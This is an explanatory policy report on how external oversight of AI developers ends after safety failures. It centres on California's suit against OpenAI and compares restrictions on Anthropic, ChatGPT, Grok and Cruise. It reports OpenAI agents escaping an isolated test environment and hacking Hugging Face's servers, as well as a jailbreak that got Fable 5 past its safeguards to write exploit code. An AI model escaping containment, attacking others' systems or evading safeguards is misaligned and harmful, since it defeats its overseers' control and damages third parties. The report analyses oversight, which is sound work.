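# Ending external oversight of an AI developer after a safety failure

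## What external oversight is and who can end it

External oversight of an AI developer is supervision or restriction of the company by an outside body that can enforce it, such as a court, prosecutor or regulator. It usually follows a serious safety failure. Few such arrangements are permanent, so someone must eventually decide whether the company still needs oversight. Banks, aircraft makers and police departments have faced this decision many times, but AI developers hardly ever have.

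California is asking a court to impose this kind of oversight on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, after an incident at the company that July. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

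Bonta brings two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, which means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society.

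OpenAI recently admitted to the California Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. NPR noted in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that this number, the most quoted in the case, is higher than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and higher than outside researchers have found. It counts losses of control that the company itself reported, and IBTimes UK rightly warned against reading it as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, as quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

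In its suit, California asks for injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a civil penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation it proves. Engadget, in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), reported that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If the court instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the July attack that EconoTimes reported in *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), each would owe $44 million. Surrendering profits might cost more than either, but only the injunction would put OpenAI under continuing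 supervision.

OpenAI has so far responded that the state singled out one company for an industry-wide problem. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office. Bonta defended the suit in his weekly newsletter on 22 November (Reuters, *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*). The case remains at the stage of allegations, and no ruling on either claim had emerged by early December.

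If California wins, a judge will write the order and decide whether to change or end it. Section 3424 of the state's Civil Code lets a court modify or dissolve a final injunction when the facts have materially changed, the law has changed, or doing so would serve the ends of justice. Bonta could support or oppose such a request, but only the court could grant it. If the two sides settle, they can choose a different form of order that lets someone else decide when it ends.

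### The forms an order can take

Here, "order" means the legal instrument that creates the oversight, whether a judgment, a settlement or an agency decision. The table shows the usual position in the United States, but some orders depart from it.

| Form | Who imposes it | Who can end it | Must a judge approve the ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Injunction:** a court order to do something or to stop doing it | A court, at the request of a government or a private party | The same court, or a higher court on appeal | Yes, unless the injunction has an end date |
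| **Consent decree:** a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce | The parties agree the terms and a court adopts them | The court, at the request of one party or both | Yes, unless the decree has an end date |
| **Monitor under a criminal settlement:** an independent person or team who checks compliance and reports on it | Prosecutors, by agreement with the company; a judge, if the monitor is part of a sentence | Prosecutors under an agreement; the judge under a sentence | Usually not under an agreement; yes under a sentence |
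| **Agency order:** a regulator's binding decision about one company | The agency, often with the company's consent | The agency, or a court that finds the order unlawful | No, if the agency itself ends it |
| **Restriction on a product or on growth:** a ban, recall, grounding or cap | A regulator, sometimes inside a wider agency order | The regulator | No, unless a court imposed it |
| **Binding agreement with an attorney general:** a contract with the state's chief legal officer | The attorney general and the company, by signing | The two signatories, on the agreement's terms | No, unless they filed it in court |

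Who can end a monitorship in a criminal case depends on how the case was resolved. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges and then hold them back while the company keeps its promises, which may include paying for a monitor. A judge has to approve the delay in the criminal case, but that power is limited. In *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016), a federal appeals court in Washington held that a judge may not refuse the delay on the ground that the terms look too lenient. Whether the monitor leaves early is then largely up to the company and the prosecutors. If the company instead pleads guilty and receives a monitor as a condition of probation, the sentencing judge decides.

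A regulator has similar freedom to end restrictions on growth or on a product. The Federal Reserve capped the assets of the bank Wells Fargo in 2018 and lifted the cap in 2025 without needing a court's approval.

OpenAI is already under the last form of oversight in the table. In 2025 Bonta cleared the company's corporate restructuring after it signed a binding agreement with his office. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item relaying POLITICO's reporting, the agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The agreement was less than a year old when the agents reached Hugging Face. Such an agreement can be made quickly and changed without a judge. For the same reason, the two signatories can end it without justifying the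 decision to anyone else, and when an attorney general leaves office, that discretion passes to a successor.

A company can also be under several orders at once. The Associated Press reported that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to its chatbot. Any of those suits could lead to its own injunction or settlement, and release from one would leave the others in force.

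As of early December 2026, no court has publicly appointed a monitor over a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) because of a safety failure. The closest example is a federal judge's 2025 judgment against Google over its search monopoly, which provided for a technical committee to help enforce it and applies in part to Google's AI products. However, the committee's job is not to check whether Google's models are safe.

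### What does not count as external oversight

After July, OpenAI promised tighter controls on its agents, more isolated places to test them and more money for intervening when they misbehave, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These measures may be good, but they are not external oversight, because OpenAI can drop them without asking anyone. A pause that a company declares on its own training runs is not external oversight either, because the company can end it whenever it chooses.

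An independent assessor, an outside group that examines a developer under a contract with that developer, can be confused with a monitor. OpenAI commissioned and published an assessor's report on the July incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). An assessor may be as expert and critical as a monitor, but it sees only what the contract allows. If the developer refuses a request, the assessor can only protest or quit, while a monitor can report the refusal to a court or prosecutor with power to punish it.

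Voluntary pledges fall outside the definition too, because they impose no obligation from which a company could be released. For example, major AI companies have signed a White House-organised agreement on responsible development, but NPR pointed out that it is nonbinding.

### Four ways for an order to end

An order can stop binding a company in four ways, and only one is good evidence that the company has become safer.

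In a release for cure, the decision-maker ends the oversight order because the evidence shows a cure. A cure means that the causes of the failure have been corrected well enough that it is unlikely to recur without the oversight.

Expiry means that oversight ends on a set date. A three-year order ends after three years, whether or not the company has repaired anything, unless somebody extends it first. The date may reflect a reasonable estimate of how long repairs take, or a compromise between lawyers.

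Relaxation loosens or removes part of an order and keeps the rest. For example, a regulator might let a developer resume internal testing of a model but still ban it from selling the model. Relaxation can happen because the developer has fixed part of the problem, or simply because a requirement proved clumsy or too expensive for what it achieved.

Finally, a court or the agency itself may set an order aside because the evidence never supported it or the agency lacked the power to issue it. The decision depends on whether the order was valid when it was issued, not on whether the company has since fixed the original fault.

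Companies have an interest in presenting all four as confirmation that they are now safe, so anyone reading an announcement that oversight has "ended" should find out which one happened.

### What current AI law provides

Laws written for AI are stronger on starting oversight than on ending it.

In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission make requests of providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties under the Act, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also request measures to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the Union. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request,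 the Commission's AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Article 93 sets no time limit on a restriction, no test for lifting one and no procedure for a provider that believes it has fixed the problem. It also sets no end date for binding commitments. A provider can challenge a binding measure in the EU courts if it thinks the measure was wrong from the start. But if it accepts the measure and then repairs its model, it has to ask the Commission to withdraw the decision, and the article sets no deadline for an answer. The Commission could itself write an end date or a review clause into each decision.

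California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act creates no power to restrict a model or install a monitor when a developer breaches these duties, so it needs no rules for ending such measures. This may help explain why the caption of Bonta's complaint names two older, more general laws. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can make any orders necessary to prevent the unfair practice, including appointing a receiver to take charge of a business or its property.

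Only a bill deals in any detail with how oversight ends. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed routes, such as weapons assistance or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The Hugging Face attack fits the description of the cyberattack, but the Secretary would also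 have had to find that it revealed a risk on that scale, which is less clear.

The procedure would run as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to cure. It lapses after 45 days at the latest.
2. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the application. At the hearing the Secretary bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. After the decision the provisional order survives for 7 days at most.
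3. While the provisional order is still alive, the Secretary may replace it with a final order, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that applies on the last possible day and waits the full 30 for an answer leaves the Secretary just 5 days to do this.
4. The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time on a new finding based on the facts as they then stand.

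Every order would have to state the criteria for rescinding it and, where corrective action could remove the danger, describe that action. The developer could apply for rescission at any time and would get an answer within 14 days. After a refusal, the Secretary could summarily reject a later application that brought no substantially new facts. The order would also cover modified and derived models, including fine-tuned versions and new models trained on the original's outputs, unless it provided otherwise.

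All four endings appear in this scheme: rescission when the stated criteria are met, lapse with time, partial rescission, and a ruling by the federal district court in Washington that a final order was arbitrary or unlawful. The Secretary would also have to rescind an order if the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without it. A developer might meet that test because potential victims had patched their systems, even though it had not changed the habits that let the danger arise. Section 8 is meant to stop imminent danger, so release from an order would not prove that the developer had fixed the underlying problem.

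Sections 4 and 5 of the bill would let the federal attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in, seek injunctions to enforce duties on transparency and outside assessment. These sections are closer to existing law because they don't specify how the injunctions end, so ordinary court rules would have to determine that. Section 5 would also require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations, whose role is between that of an assessor and a monitor. The developer would choose and retain the organisation but would have to give it access to records and systems. The organisation would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. It could refer a dangerous model to the Secretary but would have no power to restrict the model.

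The bill might override part of a California order against OpenAI. Section 9 would stop states from enforcing requirements that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. It exempts generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, and both of Bonta's claims rest on such laws. But an injunction that sent a monitor into OpenAI to audit its control of catastrophic risk would impose third-party auditing on a specific AI developer. OpenAI could reasonably argue that federal law had displaced that part of the injunction, but California could reasonably reply that the law behind it applies to every business in the state.

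The argument is hypothetical for now because the FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form the Democrats' work on AI will take, and that the states might move faster.

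## How restrictions on AI companies have been lifted so far

Governments have restricted AI products several times since 2023, and most of the restrictions covered here ended within a month. The cases can be compared by what triggered each restriction, what the government demanded, who decided the company had complied, how long this took, and what evidence the public saw. The US Federal Trade Commission's order against the AI writing tool Rytr has also ended, but not because Rytr had fixed anything.

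### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national without an export licence. The order also applied inside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

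The trigger was apparently a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The administration also objected to Anthropic's response. A senior official said the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust, reported Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's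 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Lutnick's letter of 12 June told Anthropic how to apply for a licence and said that the requirement would last "until further notice", according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It contained no public list of repairs. The real demands emerged in private meetings, which a person close to the company described as almost daily. The government wanted assurances that nobody could use the models to harm the United States, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

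Lutnick himself decided when Anthropic had done enough. On 26 June he wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. More than 100 US institutions regained access, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Everyone else still needed a licence, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, eighteen days after the ban began, he withdrew it for both models. This was a kind of staged release, with stages based on who the customers were. Mythos 5 came back first, for users the government trusted, even though it had fewer safeguards than the other model.

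In his final letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, inform the government of malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models", as quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The ban had covered only two models, but the last promise also applies to models Anthropic has not built yet. Neither side has announced an end date for the promises or a penalty for breaking them. In practice, the penalty is probably that Commerce could demand licences again.

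As part of the arrangement, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

#### The new classifier and the evidence for it

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. Anthropic trained it to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report and found that it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead. However, it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

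The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it measures performance against only one known technique, and an attacker who found that technique blocked would try a variation. Anthropic did not say how many attempts the figure is based on or how the classifier performed against variations. The company also expects people to find more jailbreaks, because it thinks no developer can currently make a model immune to them.

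The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". This testing is the closest thing to an independent check in the case, but the public has only Anthropic's one-sentence summary of it. If the government's testers thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is hard to see why the models had to come off the market until Anthropic improved them.

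#### What remains unexplained

It is still unclear what danger the government was worried about. Dawn reported that Lutnick's first letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The Washington Examiner attributed the ban to fears that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Anthropic thought the problem was the jailbreak. These explanations call for different fixes. A classifier can block a dangerous request, but it can't tell whether an ordinary account holder works for a foreign intelligence service. Commerce said in June that it had evaluated "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, but Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns that led to the ban.

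The government's legal power to impose the ban is also uncertain. Export rules normally cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border. Anthropic's models stay on servers while customers send requests from elsewhere, and export-control specialists told Reuters that the regulations do not control this kind of remote access. An essay in the Harvard Law Review called the rules "a strained fit". The quick withdrawal left the question unresolved, so Commerce could try the same method again.

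The government has also not explained why it singled out Anthropic. Just Security noted speculation about a link to the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If that dispute influenced the ban, better relations could have influenced its withdrawal as much as any new safeguard did. There is no direct evidence of this, but it is difficult to rule out because the criteria are secret.

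In August, five senators wrote to six senior officials asking the administration to disclose its criteria for "imposing, narrowing, or lifting restrictions on AI models" and to explain how a company could submit technical evidence, seek reconsideration or appeal (US Senate, 2026). The administration finalised a framework for reviewing new models that month but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

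OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. There was no order to lift because OpenAI had formally agreed to the limit. But it had just seen Anthropic lose its best models overnight, so it had good reason to think refusing would be risky.

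#### Was it a safety failure?

This can reasonably be called a safety failure. Anthropic had built safeguards to stop Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks, and Amazon's researchers got past them. One result was working exploit code. A government does not have to wait for a real attack to act on such a finding, especially if it believes the company isn't taking the warning seriously.

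There is little evidence that the jailbreak was dangerous, and nobody has published evidence that it caused any harm. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment before launch.

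"Disputed safeguard failure" is therefore a fairer description. The dispute also makes it hard to classify the lifting of the restrictions as a release for cure. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, there was little to fix, and if the government was right, a filter aimed mainly at one technique was a modest fix for a danger that had justified shutting down two models worldwide.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

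Italy lifted its restriction more openly. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses and partial payment-card details. On 30 March, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT went offline there.

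The leak had drawn the regulator's attention to wider problems. In the regulator's view, OpenAI did not adequately tell people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training models on that data. The regulator also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about real people and had no system for checking users' ages.

OpenAI soon asked the regulator to lift the block. In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the regulator answered with nine demands, each with a deadline. The company had to meet seven of them by 30 April:

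- publish a notice about its use of personal data in training, and show users a link to it before they registered;
- give users and non-users tools for objecting to the use of their data;
- let people correct false personal data, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data;
- add an age gate that screened out underage users by the age they declared.

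The regulator would suspend the block as soon as OpenAI met these demands. OpenAI could meet two others after ChatGPT returned. It had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed with the regulator. It also had to submit an age-verification plan by 31 May and begin carrying it out by 30 September.

In its press release, Garante Privacy said that it would suspend its block on ChatGPT once the reasons for urgency had gone. The regulator would continue its investigation and could intervene again if OpenAI's measures proved inadequate. This allowed the service to return without a decision on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

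On 28 April OpenAI wrote that it had complied, and ChatGPT was back in Italy the same day, 29 days after the block began. According to ANSA (2023), the regulator's public statement described the measures as OpenAI had set them out in its letter. No independent test was published, although anyone could have checked many of the changes on the website.

OpenAI's changes did not fully match the regulator's demands. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records that OpenAI was still researching how to correct false statements when the service returned. In the meantime, people could request erasure, which the order allowed if correction was impossible. The age gate turned away users who said they were under 13 and admitted those who said they were 13 to 17 if they confirmed that a parent had agreed, so a child could get past it by lying.

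#### What happened after ChatGPT returned

The regulator kept checking OpenAI's compliance. In May, OpenAI reported that it had completed the information campaign through a newspaper interview, newspaper notices and a web page, with a video still to come. The regulator objected that OpenAI had never agreed the campaign with it, which the order required it to do. In September, OpenAI chose an outside firm, Yoti, to verify ages through identity documents or an estimate based on a selfie.

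In November 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The regulator found, among other violations, that the company had failed to notify it of the March 2023 leak, had not identified a legal basis before it began training, and had not carried out the earlier campaign as ordered, which was one of the original demands. The regulator had allowed the service to return about eighteen months before it made these findings.

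That decision no longer stands either. A Rome court annulled it in March 2026 because the wrong country's regulator had issued it. Under EU privacy law, one national authority normally leads cross-border cases, and Ireland's had taken over responsibility for OpenAI in February 2024. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Italian regulator should have transferred the case then, even though it had properly opened its proceedings the month before. The judge dealt only with jurisdiction and did not examine OpenAI's other objections, although Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision. The ruling therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had complied with the law.

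### The blocks on Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 and 11 January 2026. People had been using it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, often on Musk's social network X. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent notices demanding effective technical and moderation safeguards. It found the companies' replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse after it happened.

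In mid-January X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days, saying that X had introduced the required safety measures. Indonesia's communications ministry restored access on 1 February, after 22 days, having received a letter in which X described its changes. The ministry called the return conditional and said that it would keep checking the measures and could block Grok again if it found new violations.

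Each government judged compliance for itself, and neither appears to have published test results. Anyone with an account could have tested Grok by asking it for a forbidden image, as Reuters reporters did in January after X announced the new limits. They found that Grok still sexualised photographs in many cases, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented. The reporters worked from other countries, so the Indonesian and Malaysian versions may not have failed in the same way, but the results show why a company's description of a new safeguard is poor evidence that it works.

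### Cruise and the information it withheld

Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, never regained the permits it lost. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October. The department said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded in January 2024 that internet problems had interrupted employees' attempt to play the full video, and that the employees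 had failed to point out the dragging.

The department set no end date for the suspension. It told Cruise the steps required to apply for reinstatement and said it would not approve an application until the company had satisfied the department. Cruise later resumed some testing with human safety drivers, but it still lacked its driverless permits when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

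Cruise also came under a federal order because it had left the dragging out of its initial crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. In September 2024 it agreed to a consent order with the agency, which did not need a judge's approval. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to submit a plan for correcting its reporting, along with regular information about its vehicles and software. The order was to last two years, and the regulator could extend it for a third. General Motors abandoned the business about ten weeks later, before two years of supervision could show whether Cruise would change how it reported crashes.

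Cruise's experience helps explain why governments lifted the other companies' restrictions so quickly. In each of those cases, the government relied at least partly on the company's own account of its repairs. A regulator that believes a company has hidden the worst part of an accident can't rely on the company's account, so it has to gather its own evidence or keep the restriction in place. The same problem could arise in California's case against OpenAI, because the state accuses the company of obstructing its investigation.

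### What the cases share and what they lack

| Case | Trigger | Demands | Who decided | Time until release | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, United States** | Jailbreak of Fable 5, with other fears reported | Negotiated in private | Commerce Secretary | 14 days for some Mythos 5 users; 18 days in full | Company's account and press reports of letters |
| **ChatGPT, Italy** | Data leak and wider privacy concerns | Nine published demands | Data protection authority | 29 days | Demands and, later, OpenAI's replies |
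| **Grok, Malaysia** | Sexualised images of real people | Effective safeguards | Communications regulator | 12 days | Official and company statements |
| **Grok, Indonesia** | Sexualised images of real people | Measures to prevent misuse | Communications ministry | 22 days | Official and company statements |
| **Cruise, California** | Crash and disputed video | Steps given to the company | Department of Motor Vehicles | Never | Official statements and a report by Cruise's lawyers |

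Australia has no case to list here yet. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal there in June 2026, but the company does not appear to have given the government a binding undertaking that it could ask to be released from.

The restrictions that have ended were lifted before the companies could show sustained compliance, meaning that they had met the requirements continuously for a set period. A company can add a filter or publish a privacy notice in a few weeks, but it needs longer to show that it now finds its own mistakes earlier or responds better to warnings. Governments acted quickly partly because they had each blocked a popular product, and every extra day affected customers who had done nothing wrong. They might be more patient with a restriction that customers never notice, such as a limit on a developer's internal experiments.

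Independent testing was the weakest part of the process. CAISI's work on Fable 5 shows that a government can test a safeguard within weeks, but outsiders can't judge the result without knowing what the testers tried and how often they succeeded. A report could give those figures while keeping the prompts secret. Anthropic and its partners have proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. A regulator could adapt this scale to decide when to lift a restriction, but it would need to score the jailbreaks itself, since a developer has an interest in low scores.

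Only Italy published detailed criteria before it lifted its block. The criteria made its decision easier to criticise, because anyone can compare the nine demands with what OpenAI did. They also allowed the regulator to follow up, and it eventually found that the information campaign had fallen short. Indonesia reserved the right to block Grok again, and Lutnick told Anthropic in his June letter that he could revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed. But neither government published a schedule of later checks or said what result would lead it to reimpose the restriction.

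These cases offer less guidance on the kind of failure California alleges against OpenAI. Journalists could test Grok themselves, and Italians could see whether ChatGPT had a new privacy notice. Nobody outside OpenAI can check in the same way whether its agents are still escaping from test environments, so a court would need access to the company's systems and records before it could safely rely on a claim that the problem is fixed.

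## Writing the conditions for release into the order

The best time to set the conditions for ending oversight is when it begins. Both sides can still bargain then, because the company wants the lawsuit dropped or the ban lifted and the overseer wants commitments. Once the order is in force, the overseer gains little by agreeing to a clear exit and risks embarrassment if the company fails again. Knowing the conditions early also lets the company collect the right evidence. For example, if release depends on how quickly its staff catch an escaping agent, the company has to log every escape from the first day, because nobody can reconstruct those records two years later.

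The drawback of setting the conditions at the start is that everyone knows least about the problem then. In 2002 Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the judge in the US antitrust case against Microsoft, admitted that nobody in her court could write a remedy that would still suit the software industry in 2012, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2008). AI is changing at least as fast. An order can allow for this by fixing the standard the company must meet and letting an independent person update the tests for it.

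### Five designs

| How the oversight ends | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| **On a fixed date** | Both sides can plan, and the company knows that oversight won't last forever | The company can wait it out without repairing anything |
| **On a fixed date that can move** | Oversight has a default end but can outlast a delay | The two sides may fight over what justifies more time |
| **When the company meets a list of conditions** | The company has a reason to make repairs quickly, and outsiders can check the result | The list may leave out something important, and one impossible condition could make oversight permanent |
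| **When the overseer chooses** | The overseer can respond to problems that nobody foresaw | The company can't tell what would be enough, and politics or lobbying may decide |
| **When both sides agree** | Neither side can walk away alone | A company that has fixed everything has no right to leave |

Governments have used most of these designs on technology companies and banks. Cruise's federal order had an extendable term. Italy gave OpenAI a list of conditions, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo when it capped the bank's growth. Lutnick reserved the decision about Anthropic's models for himself. An overseer may also be free to end a fixed term early, as US prosecutors did for the mining company Glencore.

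For an AI developer, the best order would probably combine conditions for early release with a fixed end date. The developer could leave oversight early by meeting the conditions. Otherwise, oversight would end on the fixed date unless the overseer could prove to a judge that the problem remained. The conditions would give the developer a reason to make repairs quickly, and the end date would prevent a badly written condition from keeping it under oversight forever.

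### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI's agreement with California can end only when both sides agree, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public mission as well as profit. Attorney General Bonta agreed not to object in return for promises including that OpenAI's nonprofit would keep control. The nonprofit would own only about 26% of the company, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

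The main promises on safety are:

- When the corporation's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and has an effective right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
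- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the corporation. However, he can attend all its board meetings and must receive the safety information its directors get.

OpenAI also has to keep the attorney general informed. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's strategy committee twice a year. The nonprofit must give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority. It must also give 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control or mission, a weakening of its power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review these changes at the nonprofit's expense. But no clause expressly requires OpenAI to tell him when it loses control of an agent.

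#### How the agreement ends

Under clause 27, the agreement "can only be terminated upon written consent of both Parties". It has no end date, no scheduled review and no test for whether the failure has been fixed. Even a perfect safety record would not entitle OpenAI to leave. An attorney general has more freedom to end the agreement, since OpenAI would probably accept any offer of release.

The need for consent also makes the agreement hard to strengthen. Bonta can't add a duty unless OpenAI accepts it, which may be one reason he went to court after the July attack. Clause 23 allowed him to do so because it preserves both sides' rights in other litigation.

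Some of the promises could lapse without the attorney general's consent. The nonprofit's guaranteed control lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, and clause 2 lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give them up. The board would probably have to give 21 days' notice, since giving up the shares could change who controls the corporation. But the agreement gives the attorney general no veto, so he would have to rely on his general powers over charities to stop it.

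The agreement understandably has no test for whether a failure has been fixed, because it was a condition of a restructuring and there had been no failure. Requiring mutual consent makes sense for an arrangement that both sides expect to be permanent, but it is a poor model for oversight that follows an accident.

#### Criticism of OpenAI's compliance

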